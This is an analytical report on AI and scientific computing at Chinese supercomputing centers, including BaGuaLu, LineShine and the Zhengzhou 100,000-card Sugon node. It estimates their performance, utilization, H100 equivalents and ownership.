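The most ambitious language-model experiment on any of these machines is BaGuaLu, which a team led by Tsinghua University published in 2022. Ma and Zhai write on the project's web page, *BaGuaLu*, that the software ran a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on the new Sunway at over 1 EFLOPS in mixed precision. They also say it can train a model with 174 trillion parameters.

The experiment used about 96,000 processors, with more than 37 million cores and a combined FP16 peak of about 5.3 EFLOPS. BaGuaLu reached roughly 19 percent of that peak, which is well below the 30 to 50 percent common on a well-tuned cluster of accelerators but respectable for a machine that wasn't designed for the job. Around 2,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization would match BaGuaLu's throughput.

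The model had to be a mixture of experts. In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. Training a dense model of 14.5 trillion parameters on a trillion tokens would take about 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or almost three years at 1 EFLOPS. In a mixture of experts, a small network called a router picks the experts for each token, so adding experts adds parameters without much more arithmetic.

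BaGuaLu combined data parallelism, in which copies of the same layers work on different text as in PanGu-α's training, with expert parallelism, in which processors hold different experts. A training step therefore goes roughly as follows:

1. Each processor runs its own text through the shared layers, and the router chooses experts for each token.
2. The processors send the tokens to wherever the chosen experts are.
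3. The experts process the tokens and send the results back.
4. After the model has made its predictions, the corrections travel back through the layers in reverse. The processors then average their corrections to the shared layers.

Nearly all the parameters belong to experts, and each processor can update the experts it holds without sending their parameters elsewhere. The system only has to average the much smaller set of shared parameters across the whole machine. This is why the parameter count can grow so large.

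Sending the tokens is harder, because in a direct exchange among 96,000 processors, each one might have to send a message to each of the 95,999 others, in layer after layer. A common remedy is to split the exchange into two stages. If the processors form 375 groups of 256, each can first exchange data with the 255 others in its group and then with one processor in each of the other 374 groups. Each processor then sends 629 messages instead of 95,999. The messages are larger, but the network handles a few large messages far better than many tiny ones.

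The router can also cause delays. If it sends too many tokens to one expert, the processor holding that expert falls behind and all the others have to wait, so engineers adjust the training to spread tokens more evenly.

The machine had enough memory for either model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 14.5-trillion-parameter model needs about 232TB, or 2.4GB per processor. The 174-trillion-parameter model needs 2.8 petabytes, or 29GB per processor, which leaves two thirds of the memory for intermediate results. The larger claim is therefore plausible, but it mainly means that the model fits and the software can run training steps.

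Fully training a model takes weeks or months of steps on a large body of text, until the model's error is as low as the developers' budget allows. They can then test the model on tasks and release it. BaGuaLu measured speed and scale, and the team doesn't appear to have released a finished 14.5-trillion-parameter model or any test scores for one.

Such a model would also have needed an enormous amount of text. If it had 10,000 experts in each layer and sent each token to one of them, then out of a trillion tokens, each expert would be trained on an average of 100 million, far too few to make good use of its parameters. Developers have since trained models with a few hundred experts per layer, such as Intern-S1-Pro, which has 512, on much more text.

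Processor failures would have made a long training run difficult. If each processor failed on average once in ten years, one of the 96,000 would fail about every 55 minutes. A checkpoint of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model takes up about 200TB, so saving one would take over three minutes at 1TB per second. Even at the best interval between checkpoints, about 20 minutes, saving checkpoints and redoing lost work would take around a third of the machine's time.

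A smaller model would have been more realistic. In 2022, the new Sunway had enough raw speed to do the arithmetic for GPT-3 in less than four days, assuming a sustained 1 EFLOPS. At the same speed, Pengcheng Mind's first 1.5 trillion tokens would have taken three weeks and GPT-4 almost eight months. These are ideal times. They leave out interruptions, and BaGuaLu's speed may not carry over to dense models like GPT-3.

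Tsinghua instead trained GLM-130B, its best-known model of that year, on Nvidia A100s. WuDao 2.0 is the most likely example of a large language model trained on the new Sunway, since BAAI trained it on an unnamed Chinese supercomputer that may well have been that machine. But the model had little visible use, and it is unclear how much text BAAI trained it on.

### AI work since BaGuaLu

Since 2022, published AI work on the new Sunway has mostly put neural networks inside scientific simulations. One example is Guo and colleagues' simulation of how liquid oxygen and methane burn in a rocket engine. Calculating the chemistry in every cell of the simulated space is extremely slow, so they replaced these calculations with a trained network. They used another network to predict properties such as density and viscosity.

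The simulation covered 618 billion cells and ran on 98,304 processors at 1.19 EFLOPS in mixed FP16 precision, 22 percent of peak. It was about 2.7 times as fast as the same simulation in FP32. Its utilization was nearly the same as BaGuaLu's, and it produced a result engineers can use. However, the Sunway ran networks that the researchers had trained beforehand, so the work provides little evidence of the machine's value for training.

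The quantum many-body project trained neural networks on the Sunway to represent the state of many interacting particles, which would take an impossible amount of memory to write out in full. *PWDFT-SW* reports that the method scaled to 40 million cores. The networks are tiny compared with language models, and the method generates its own training data by sampling possible states of the particles.

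The Wuxi center presented several AI projects in June 2026, including Liyun, a weather model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead, according to 紫牛新闻's *无锡超算发布六项成果，智能计算应用服务平台同步启动* (2026). The center also presented a new drug-screening service and a digital wind tunnel, and said both use Chinese supercomputers. It did not say which machine Liyun was trained on.

In May 2023, Tianjin's supercomputing center also released a language model, Tianhe Tianyuan, trained on Chinese data, according to Ma, Liu and Yang (2023) in *China unveils supercomputer-powered rival to ChatGPT*. The article credits "domestic supercomputing and intelligent computing platforms", so much of the training may have run on ordinary AI accelerators. Tianyuan never became a serious rival to ChatGPT, or to the models that Baidu and Alibaba released that spring.

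More recently, the center has focused on science. In June 2026 it began building an AI "training ground" on the new Tianhe, according to *天河“文曲星元”科学智能（AI4S）训练场启动建设* (2026), a report by Tianjin's public radio station, 天津广播. Researchers were already using it to train models for drug discovery, materials, climate prediction and nuclear fusion.

The center's overall workload is similarly varied. It handles more than 20,000 jobs a day for over 10,000 organizations, 天津广播 reported in October 2026. Most of these jobs must be small, since so many share the center's machines. A language-model run that took a whole machine for two months would displace many of them. Guangzhou, which had over 300,000 users by late 2023, would face the same problem with Xingyi. The center there named large-model training as a purpose of the machine but doesn't appear to have announced a major language model trained on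 it.

### Separate AI partitions

Some centers have begun installing separate AI systems instead of relying on their scientific processors. The largest by far, with 60,000 accelerators, is at the Zhengzhou center's site. Tianjin's is much smaller, but the center already includes it in its services.

On May 29, 2026, the Tianjin center launched a platform that combines the Tianhe-3 supercomputer with a Chinese-made exascale AI system and an exabyte of data storage, according to gmt8press' *Tianjin releases Ultra-Intelligence Number Three Hundred Billion Trillion-Level Fusion Device Platform* (2026). The English title is a garbled translation of a Chinese phrase for three systems at the scale of 10¹⁸. For the AI system, that means at least 1 EFLOPS, or 1,000P. The announcement doesn't give the numerical precision or name the accelerators.

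If the AI system has about 1,000P at 16 bits, it has roughly 1,000 H100e. It would be as fast as Cloud Brain II and a tenth as fast as the running part of Cloud Brain III. About 1,300 Ascend 910Cs could provide that speed. If the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the system is half as fast at 16 bits. Either way, it has much less 16-bit compute on paper than the new Sunway, though its hardware and software are probably better suited to training.

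Meng Xiangfei, the Tianjin center's chief scientist, said in *Science and Technology Daily* that the platform connects high-precision computing, AI training and simulation in one architecture. For example, researchers could simulate a material on Tianhe-3, store the results and use them to train a neural network on the adjacent computer. This is useful for science, but it doesn't make the two computers one large training cluster.

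Wuxi's plans are at an earlier stage. In June 2026 its center launched an AI computing service and said it was speeding up development of a supernode system based on next-generation Chinese chips. The system is meant to handle every precision from FP64 down, so one machine could serve both simulation and AI. The center hasn't announced the system's size or opening date, and the system counts only as planned capacity.

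Guangzhou's position is harder to judge. Lockwood's *Tianhe-3* page records an upgrade to Xingyi in 2025, but the technical details are not public. The upgrade may have added AI accelerators, more of the existing processors or both.

Tianjin is also working with NUDT and others on a prototype that would link a supercomputer, an AI system and a quantum computer. They plan to finish it by the end of 2027 and use it for problems such as planning robots' routes.

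## LineShine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen

LineShine (灵晟) runs simulations and AI on the same chips, whereas Tianjin added a separate AI system to its supercomputer. Each of LineShine's 45,360 processors contains circuits for multiplying matrices. Their combined 16-bit peak is about 10,900P, slightly more than that of the running part of Cloud Brain III. AI training on LineShine has so far reached a much smaller share of peak performance than the standard benchmarks have.

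### The LX2 processor

LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. An LX2 has 304 Arm cores, so the machine has 13.8 million cores. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the human brain, gives the same number of nodes as Dongarra. Some earlier reports gave 20,480 nodes, the number that several research teams used, and others gave 47,000 processors. PC Gamer's *China's upcoming all-CPU supercomputer plans to add an extra 47,000 processors* treats the 47,000 as an expansion, but it is more likely the total for the complete machine, including several hundred nodes that took no part in the TOP500 test.

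Every core has a matrix unit, which works by outer products. The unit takes eight FP64 numbers from a column of one matrix and eight from a row of another. It multiplies each number in the column by each number in the row and adds the 64 products to a running table. After it has gone through all the columns and rows, the table holds a finished block of the result. Each product takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one step makes 128. At 1.55 GHz, the peak of one processor is

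$$304 \times 128 \times 1.55 \times 10^{9}\ \text{operations/s} = 60.3\ \text{TFLOPS (FP64)}$$

That is about four times what the cores' ordinary vector units could reach, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026).

The processor package also contains 32GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI accelerators use. The HBM supplies about 4TB per second. Another 256GB of ordinary DDR5 memory sits outside the package and is about 17 times slower. At FP64, an LX2 can do 15 operations for every byte it reads from HBM, while the new Sunway's processor can do 45 for every byte it reads from memory. The LX2's cores therefore need to reuse each number only a third as often as the Sunway's to run at full speed.

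The fast memory helps with real simulations. LineShine leads the HPCG ranking with 22.0 PFLOPS, nearly 60 times the speed of Sunway TaihuLight. This is only 0.8 percent of LineShine's FP64 peak.

### What the design gains and costs

In most of the largest supercomputers, ordinary processors prepare data and send it to accelerators, which do the heavy arithmetic. The transfers take time, and programmers must decide which chip runs each part of a program. On LineShine, the same core can multiply matrices and then do work that doesn't suit a matrix unit.

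In a language model's attention step, which relates each token to the others, matrix multiplications alternate with exponentials. An LX2 core can do the multiplications on its matrix unit and the exponentials on its vector unit. According to Dongarra, interleaving instructions for the two units raised the number completed per clock cycle by up to 1.59 times.

Ordinary Arm programs should run on LineShine without being optimized first. Scientists can then rewrite only the slow parts, which is easier than the redesign that OpenFOAM needed on the Sunway.

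Some of these gains are smaller than they appear. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced from first place, also avoids much of the copying because its AMD chips combine processor cores and a GPU around a shared memory. LineShine's programmers still have to move data between two memories, HBM and DDR5. The 304 cores form eight groups of 38, and each group has just 4GB of HBM next to it, so a larger working set has to be moved back and forth.

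The main drawback is slow AI arithmetic. A general-purpose core uses part of its area and power for jobs such as decoding instructions and predicting which one comes next. An LX2 draws 690 watts, about as much as an H100, and has 90 percent of the H100's peak speed in FP64 but only 24 percent in FP16.

The manufacturing process may explain part of that gap, since a less advanced process makes a chip slower at every precision, but it can't explain why the gap is so much wider at 16 bits. Nvidia devoted far more of its chip to low-precision arithmetic, so an H100 is almost fifteen times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, whereas an LX2 is four times as fast.

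Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* attributes China's CPU-only machines largely to US restrictions on GPUs. The restrictions probably mattered, but other Chinese designers have found accelerators for a comparable machine. According to the Guangdong High Performance Computing Society, LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, argues for the CPU-only approach on the technical grounds that CPUs and GPUs coordinate poorly and that her design lets one machine do both simulation and AI efficiently.

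### Benchmark speeds and H100 equivalents

LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations in about four and a half hours for its TOP500 entry. It ran at 2.198 EFLOPS, 80 percent of its FP64 peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan reached 1.809 EFLOPS. LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts and did about 15 percent less work per watt than El Capitan, so the lack of accelerators lowers its FP64 efficiency only slightly.

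The ranking was different on the mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then refines the answer to FP64 accuracy. El Capitan came first with 16.7 EFLOPS, 9.2 times its Linpack speed, and LineShine came fourth with 7.92 EFLOPS, 3.6 times its own. Better programming could hardly have raised LineShine's result much, because the LX2's peak speed is only four times as high at FP16 as at FP64.

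| Precision | Peak of one LX2 | Peak of LineShine | Measured | H100s with the same peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 TFLOPS | 2.74 EFLOPS | 2.198 EFLOPS (Linpack) | 40,800 |
| FP16 | 241.2 TFLOPS | 10.9 EFLOPS | 7.92 EFLOPS (HPL-MxP) | 11,100 |
| INT8 | 960 TOPS | 40.2–43.5 EOPS | No published result | 20,300–22,000 |

The INT8 peak is a range because Dongarra's figures are slightly inconsistent. He reports a total of 40.2 EOPS, but multiplying his per-node speed by 22,680 nodes gives 43.5 EOPS. The total may cover fewer nodes.

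LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s at FP16 and 20,000 or slightly more at INT8, because switching from FP16 to INT8 makes the LX2 four times as fast but the H100 only twice as fast. ChinaTalk counts H100 equivalents by 8-bit speed, so its method would rate LineShine about twice as highly as the 16-bit method does.

The FP16 figure is the better guide to training performance. INT8 is often precise enough for running a trained model, but its values are evenly spaced. The corrections made to a model during training vary widely in size, and many of the small ones would round to zero in INT8. Developers who train at 8 bits generally use FP8, a floating-point format that covers a much wider range. The H100 supports FP8 at the same speed as INT8, but FP8 isn't among the formats Dongarra lists for the LX2. The LX2 does support BF16, so it avoids the overflow problem that the Kaiyuan team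 worked around on Ascend 910As.

Both conversions compare theoretical peaks, not training speeds. LineShine reached 72 percent of its peak on HPL-MxP, but that benchmark is a regular problem made of very large matrices. Neural networks involve smaller matrices, more data movement and many operations that the matrix units can't do.

LineShine still led the TOP500 in November 2026. According to TOP500 (2026), the top ten hadn't changed since June and no other large Chinese system had entered. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result might show more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. The benchmark results support this view, since LineShine is first in FP64 but well behind El Capitan at low precision. The ranking also omits many of the largest AI clusters because their owners don't submit results.

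### Simulations and their efficiency

Much of the published work done on LineShine combines simulation with AI. One project simulates the whole Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a one-kilometer grid. Neural networks replace some of the slowest physical calculations and reduce the computing required by 62 percent. The coupled model simulates about one year of climate per day of computing.

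A related AI model of the atmosphere produces 30-day forecasts. It starts from 10,240 slightly different versions of the current weather, so forecasters can see how uncertain the result is. The complete cycle, including adjusting the starting conditions to match observations, takes two hours on 20,000 nodes. Its scaling efficiency is 65.8 percent, so it runs at about two thirds of the speed it would reach if adding nodes caused no losses.

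Another project screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. An AI model proposed molecules that chemists could make from known reactions, and slower physical simulations periodically checked and corrected the model. Weak-scaling efficiency was 80.9 percent, and strong-scaling efficiency, measured with the total work fixed as nodes are added, was 65.8 percent.

Turbulence research relies more on conventional simulation. A completed run simulated fluid flow near a wall for 1.5 million time steps, and a second run at about twice the Reynolds number (a measure of how turbulent the flow is) was under way in June 2026. The researchers stored most numbers in FP32 and kept FP64 for the calculations most sensitive to error, which saved memory and bandwidth.

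LineShine's main applications have an average scaling efficiency of 84.4 percent, but utilization can still be low. The brain simulation in *CerebroSim*, for example, models 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 nodes. Its weak scaling is 91 percent efficient, but it runs at 24.4 PFLOPS, only 1.1 percent of those nodes' FP64 peak. Signals between neurons require a lot of communication and memory access but little arithmetic.

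### Models of atomic forces

The best evidence on AI training comes from models that predict the forces between atoms. Researchers need these forces to simulate materials and molecules. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, and a neural network trained on their results can be about a hundred times as fast.

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes training models with up to 11.5 billion parameters on 473 million arrangements of atoms. The largest model is a mixture of experts that uses 2.9 billion parameters at a time. On 20,480 nodes, it reached 1.2 EFLOPS in FP32, or 24 percent of peak at that precision. Weak scaling from 2,560 to 20,480 nodes was 90 percent efficient.

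The team fully trained only its smallest model, which has 1.09 billion parameters. It used the two larger ones to measure speed, much like BaGuaLu on the Sunway. The small model performed well on tests covering crystals, molecules and catalysts, so the method produces useful science. The experiment doesn't show that LineShine can sustain a large training run for weeks.

Zhou and colleagues ran the same software on a second Chinese supercomputer, CNIS, which has 45,056 accelerators. This allows a rare direct comparison of the two designs.

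| | LineShine | CNIS |
|---|---|---|
| Processors doing the arithmetic | 40,960 LX2s | 45,056 accelerators |
| FP32 peak | 4,940 PFLOPS | 2,951 PFLOPS |
| Training speed, 11.5-billion-parameter model | 1,200 PFLOPS | 1,048 PFLOPS |
| Share of FP32 peak | 24% | 36% |
| Speedup from optimizing the software | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |

LineShine's FP32 peak was 67 percent higher, but it trained the model only 14 percent faster. Software was an important reason for the gap. PyTorch can run communication and computation at the same time on a GPU, but its CPU version lacks that feature, so the team had to build a substitute. They assigned 32 of every 38 cores to computation and five to communication, and left one for the operating system.

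They also had to manage the two memories by hand. While the cores worked on one layer in HBM, a separate data-moving engine fetched the next layer from DDR5, which increased memory bandwidth by up to 1.4 times. These and other changes cut the time for a training step on an eighth of the nodes from 40.7 seconds to 8.1 seconds.

Much of this work only has to happen once, so later teams should find LineShine easier to use. The comparison would probably look worse for LineShine with a language model, which can use FP16, than with the force models, which need FP32. A CNIS accelerator is about seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, while an LX2 is only twice as fast.

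The network is one of LineShine's strengths. Each node has a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, the same as a CNIS node, which has about eight times the 16-bit speed. Capacity is scarcer higher up in the network. Dongarra gives at least 3.5 petabits per second between the two halves of the machine, roughly a fifth of what the nodes' own connections could carry. Training that keeps most traffic within small groups of nodes should run well, but sending tokens to experts across the machine would be slower.

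Starting the software on all 20,480 nodes took 24 minutes. That delay hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks without a failure, but it would add up if every processor failure forced a full restart.

### Large-model training

A second AI project on LineShine trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model to compress satellite images and other observations of the Earth. The training run averaged 1.54 EFLOPS in BF16 on 20,480 nodes and briefly reached 2.16 EFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware. The 1.54 EFLOPS figure is the speed of this run, although Tom's Hardware presents it in its headline as the speed of LineShine.

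The average is about 16 percent of those nodes' 16-bit peak, which is low even compared with the 19 percent BaGuaLu reached on the older Sunway. It equals the output of about 3,900 H100s at 40 percent utilization. By peak performance, the same nodes equal 10,000 H100s, so in this run LineShine performed like a much smaller AI machine than its peak suggests. Better software could raise the figure, as it did for the force models.

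No published evidence shows that anyone has trained a large language model on LineShine. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* does list large-scale AI model training among the center's aims for the machine, along with molecular dynamics, fluid simulation and life sciences. The Guangdong society mentions training and inference of large scientific models, which could refer to the force and Earth-observation models.

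LineShine's work with language models is mainly inference, which means running models that are already trained. Mujtaba's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs* reports that the machine's software platform was to support models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) lists large-model inference among the machine's uses so far.

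The LX2 is better suited to inference than to training. A 7-billion-parameter model fits in one processor's HBM, which is fast enough to generate up to 285 tokens per second for one user, compared with about 240 on an H100 and 22 on a Sunway processor. Reaching that limit would require the software to spread the model evenly over the LX2's eight groups of cores. Larger models would need several processors or the much slower DDR5.

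### Who paid, and who made the processor

LineShine is in Guangming Science City, the same district as Cloud Brain III's permanent site. Shenzhen's 2026 list of major projects lists the city's science and technology innovation bureau and the company that develops the district as responsible for the center's upgrade. A June 2023 building permit lists the bureau's predecessor as the user of the land, which the city had allocated without a sale. Shenzhen therefore probably paid for most of the project, although the central government may have contributed.

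The final cost doesn't appear to be public. While TaihuLight still led the TOP500, a manager at the center expected an investment of about 3 billion yuan ($470 million) in an exascale machine. That would be about 66,000 yuan for each of LineShine's 45,360 processors, roughly half the 2024 price of an Ascend 910B card, and the 3 billion would also have to cover the network, storage and cooling. Hardware development only started in 2023, so the actual cost may well be higher.

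The processor's maker is also officially unknown. TOP500 lists the whole system's manufacturer as Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, another name for the supercomputing center. Dongarra writes that neither the LX2's manufacturer nor its production process is stated.

Huawei is the most likely designer or partner. Jon Peddie, a chip analyst, calls the processor the "Huawei LX2". Huawei already designs Arm server processors under the Kunpeng name, and Zhou and colleagues used its Kunpeng mathematics library on LineShine. But a library for Arm chips could also work on another company's Arm processor. Tom's Hardware says the chip could also be a joint design with the center or the work of a separate state-backed developer.

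The Guangdong society describes the LX2's memory as the first Chinese-made HBM, but it adapted its article from the center's announcement, and the memory's maker isn't public. A Chinese supply of HBM would matter beyond LineShine because AI accelerators need it too and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. LineShine's processors contain about 1.45 petabytes of HBM, the amount that 11,300 Ascend 910Cs would need.

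A Shenzhen official quoted by Jon Peddie Research said LineShine showed "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack". This is overstated if it covers the processor's instruction set, which comes from the British company Arm, or software such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. The claim is more plausible for the hardware, but outsiders can't confirm it without knowing who made the chips and where.

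## The Zhengzhou node of the national supercomputing internet

The largest AI machine in China's national supercomputing system is the core node of the national supercomputing internet (国家超算互联网), a network that sells time on machines around the country. The node is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, and isn't one of the national centers' own computers. It probably has about 100,000 Chinese accelerators, which would give it nearly five times the peak 16-bit performance of the running part of Cloud Brain III.

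### How the network sells computing time

The national supercomputing internet opened in April 2024. *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology guided its construction. The network has much the same aim as Peng Cheng Laboratory's C2NET but grew out of the supercomputing centers.

Customers register on the network's website, SCNet, which sells storage, whole servers, and time on AI accelerators and conventional supercomputers. In Yang's article, Cao Zhennan, deputy director of a national engineering center for high-performance computers, compares the site to the online shops JD.com and Taobao. By the end of 2025, it had more than 7,200 products and had received as many as 1.03 million jobs in a day. Users can also describe a task in ordinary language. An AI agent then divides it into steps, picks the models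 and finds machines to run them, according to the World Internet Conference.

New users get 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens of model use and 500GB of storage free. 科学网's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！* (2026) values the package at about 1,000 yuan ($150), so a card-hour is worth at most about 5 yuan. Two hundred card-hours equal 25 hours on an eight-card server, which is enough to adapt a small model but not to train a large one.

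By July 2026 the network had over 1.4 million users, 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 accelerators, according to 人民日报's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026). If the core node has 100,000 of those accelerators, it has 40 percent of the total. The core node also manages the network's operations and schedules its resources, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026).

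An engineer at the node told Henan Daily, the provincial newspaper, that Zhengzhou suits AI training because data travels quickly from there to the rest of the country. The paper's *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (2026) puts the delay to most major cities at under 5 milliseconds. The short delay helps people elsewhere who use a finished model, but it makes little difference to training, because the accelerators exchange data inside the machine room, where a message takes about a microsecond.

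### From 30,000 cards to 100,000

Sugon built the node from clusters it calls scaleX. Each cluster has 16 cabinets of 640 cards, or 10,240 cards in total, according to *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (李, 2025). Three clusters began trial operation on February 5, 2026, and by April 14 there were six. The rounded figures of 30,000 and 60,000 cards therefore correspond to 30,720 and 61,440.

The April figure is reliable. Sugon repeated it in May in its *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange about a planned bond issue. The company had a reason to present its products favorably, but false statements in such a document can bring legal penalties.

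The node officially opened on July 9. A day later Sugon announced the completion of the Sugon 8000 (曙光8000), which it calls China's first entirely domestic 100,000-card AI cluster. The Sugon 8000 is the machine at the Zhengzhou node. Henan Daily's reporters saw cabinets in the machine room on July 16 marked "Dengfeng" (登峰), the name of this version of the Sugon 8000. Global Times reported that the whole node has just over 100,000 cards, so the earlier 60,000 must be part of that total. Ten scaleX clusters would have 102,400 cards.

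Sugon also exhibited the 8000 in Shanghai in July and at a supercomputing conference in October. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) called the October showing the debut of the "physical system". The complete machine weighs 1,500 tonnes, so visitors presumably saw only a few of its cabinets.

It is less certain whether all 100,000 cards are running. Wang and Ma describe the system as "capable of supporting" that many, which could also describe a machine with empty slots. On July 31 a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, said that "tens of thousands" (数万) of Chinese AI chips were running stably at the node, according to China Science Daily's *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (2026). That would be an odd way to describe 100,000. The spokesperson may have used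 the April figure, or the newest cards may still have been in testing.

The best estimate is that Zhengzhou has about 100,000 cards installed, with 60,000 as a safe minimum for the number running. The national network's total supports the larger number, since it rose from "more than 200,000" accelerators in April to 250,000 in July, enough to include 40,000 new cards at Zhengzhou. In October, Wang and Ma also reported that more than 20 applications had run on the full system. The node's internal network is designed to connect slightly more cards than the estimate, over 110,000.

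Henan Daily wrongly describes the 8000 as the world's only single 100,000-card cluster. xAI had one in 2024, with faster chips.

### Who owns the node

The node is in the Zhengdong New District, beside a lake that provides its cooling water. Henan Daily treats it as a separate institution from the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, though the two are easy to confuse. The center's own machine, Songshan, passed its official inspection in 2020. The center has used Chinese hardware for a geological model and for an AI agent that forecasts the weather.

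The science ministry guided the network, and the planning agency presented the node as a model for national computing infrastructure. Henan's governor, Wang Kai, and Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, announced the opening together. Nothing suggests that the Zhengzhou supercomputing center owns a share of the node. What the ministry, the province and the city each contributed doesn't appear to be public.

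In its reply to the stock exchange, Sugon said it built the clusters under contract (承建). A contractor normally hands a machine over to a customer, so this is some evidence that Sugon doesn't own the hardware. It isn't conclusive, because Sugon also operates computing centers and invests in some of them.

The company and the public project are also hard to separate. Li Jun heads the national engineering center where Cao is deputy director, and Sugon leads another state-backed innovation center for advanced computing.

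The Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used to control Sugon through an asset-management company. In April 2026 Sugon announced in *关于控股股东、实际控制人变化的提示性公告* (2026) that it no longer had a controlling shareholder, because the institute's stake had fallen to 14.68 percent and no shareholder could choose most of the board.

The change was mainly a legal reclassification. The institute already held 14.68 percent of Sugon in May 2025, according to the company's list of its ten largest shareholders (2025). The next-largest registered holder, a Hong Kong clearing company that holds shares for many investors, had 3.20 percent. The institute can't dictate decisions with such a stake, but it probably has more influence than any other shareholder.

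The cluster is therefore best treated as a state-backed shared facility built by a partly state-owned company. In practice it resembles an AI computing center, since it rents capacity to many users. It shouldn't be counted among the national supercomputing centers' holdings, and there isn't enough evidence to count it as Sugon's.

### The accelerator and its speed

The accelerators almost certainly use chips from Hygon, a Chinese designer of processors and DCUs, its name for accelerators. Sugon's announcement, carried in 今日热点网's *曙光8000正式落成，国产AI基础设施正式迈入十万卡时代* (2026), lists Hygon among the machine's chip suppliers. Sugon disclosed in 中国证券报 (2026) that Hygon supplies processors and DCUs for its servers, and valued its own stake in Hygon at 7.03 billion yuan. Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months* attributes the cards to Sugon itself, which is consistent with the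 other sources if Sugon builds cards around Hygon's chips. The exact model isn't public.

Sugon gives the speed of one scaleX cluster as over 5 EFLOPS, which implies at least

$$\frac{5{,}000\ \text{PFLOPS}}{10{,}240\ \text{cards}} \approx 0.488\ \text{PFLOPS} = 488\ \text{TFLOPS per card}$$

or about half an H100 if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Sugon's announcements don't state the precision. If the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, each card is only a quarter as fast as an H100.

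Tests on CNIS, the second computer on which Zhou and colleagues trained their models of atomic forces, make the 16-bit reading more likely. CNIS has 45,056 accelerators, each with an FP32 peak of 65.5 TFLOPS. They are about seven times as fast in FP16, or roughly 460 TFLOPS each, which is within 6 percent of Sugon's figure. CNIS may well be part of the Zhengzhou node. Its size fits a machine that grew from 30,000 to 60,000 cards that spring, and its name could be an English abbreviation for the network.

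| Precision | Peak per card | Peak of 100,000 cards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Not public | Not public | Sugon lists FP64 as supported |
| FP32 | About 65 TFLOPS | About 6,500P | CNIS, if it uses the same card |
| FP16 | 460–490 TFLOPS | 46,000–49,000P | CNIS and Sugon's cluster figure |
| INT8 | Perhaps 980 TOPS | Perhaps 98,000 POPS | Assumes twice the FP16 speed |

*依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (2026), by the Henan broadcaster Elephant News, equates one second of the node's peak output with 200 years of calculation by all of humanity. This implies a similar total. If 8.2 billion people each did one operation per second for 200 years, they would complete about 5.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a 52-EFLOPS machine does in a second. The comparison probably comes from Sugon's own figure, so it confirms the total Sugon had in mind but not the precision.

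The same piece contains some evidence for a lower speed. It gives Henan's total as 60 EFLOPS and says a China Unicom data center in the province already has over 20. Adding a 50-EFLOPS node would bring those two sites alone to more than 70. The provincial total may be out of date or leave out part of the node, but the mismatch could also arise if Sugon had quoted an 8-bit speed.

| Date and status | Cards | 16-bit peak | H100e | H100e if Sugon's figure is 8-bit |
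|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, trial operation | 30,720 | 15,000P | 15,200 | 7,600 |
| April 2026, running | 61,440 | 30,000P | 30,300 | 15,200 |
| July 2026, reported complete | About 100,000 | 48,800P | 49,400 | 24,700 |
| Most that one network supports | About 110,000 | 53,700P | 54,300 | 27,200 |

The best estimate for the complete machine is 48,800P, or about 49,000 H100e. The cautious minimum is about 15,000 H100e, which assumes that the machine has 60,000 cards and that Sugon's figure is for 8-bit computation. Even that minimum is more than either the running part of Cloud Brain III or LineShine provides at 16 bits.

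In February, Cao said in Yang's article that the node's computing capacity equaled a fifth to a quarter of China's total in 2025. The National Data Administration put that total at 1,590 EFLOPS, and even the complete machine would equal only 3 percent of it. Cao may have been counting only certain kinds of computing.

### Cabinets and the scaleFabric network

Each scaleX cabinet is a supernode of 640 cards with a combined peak of about 312P, slightly more than Huawei's 384-card supernode, which fills 16 cabinets. Packing the cards together keeps the links between them short but concentrates the heat. Sugon's design allows up to 750 kilowatts per cabinet, so 160 cabinets could draw up to 120 megawatts.

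Air can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so the computers sit in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C. The hot components turn it into vapor, which carries the heat to a condenser and returns as liquid. Sugon says that cooling and other overheads add only 4 percent to the computers' power use.

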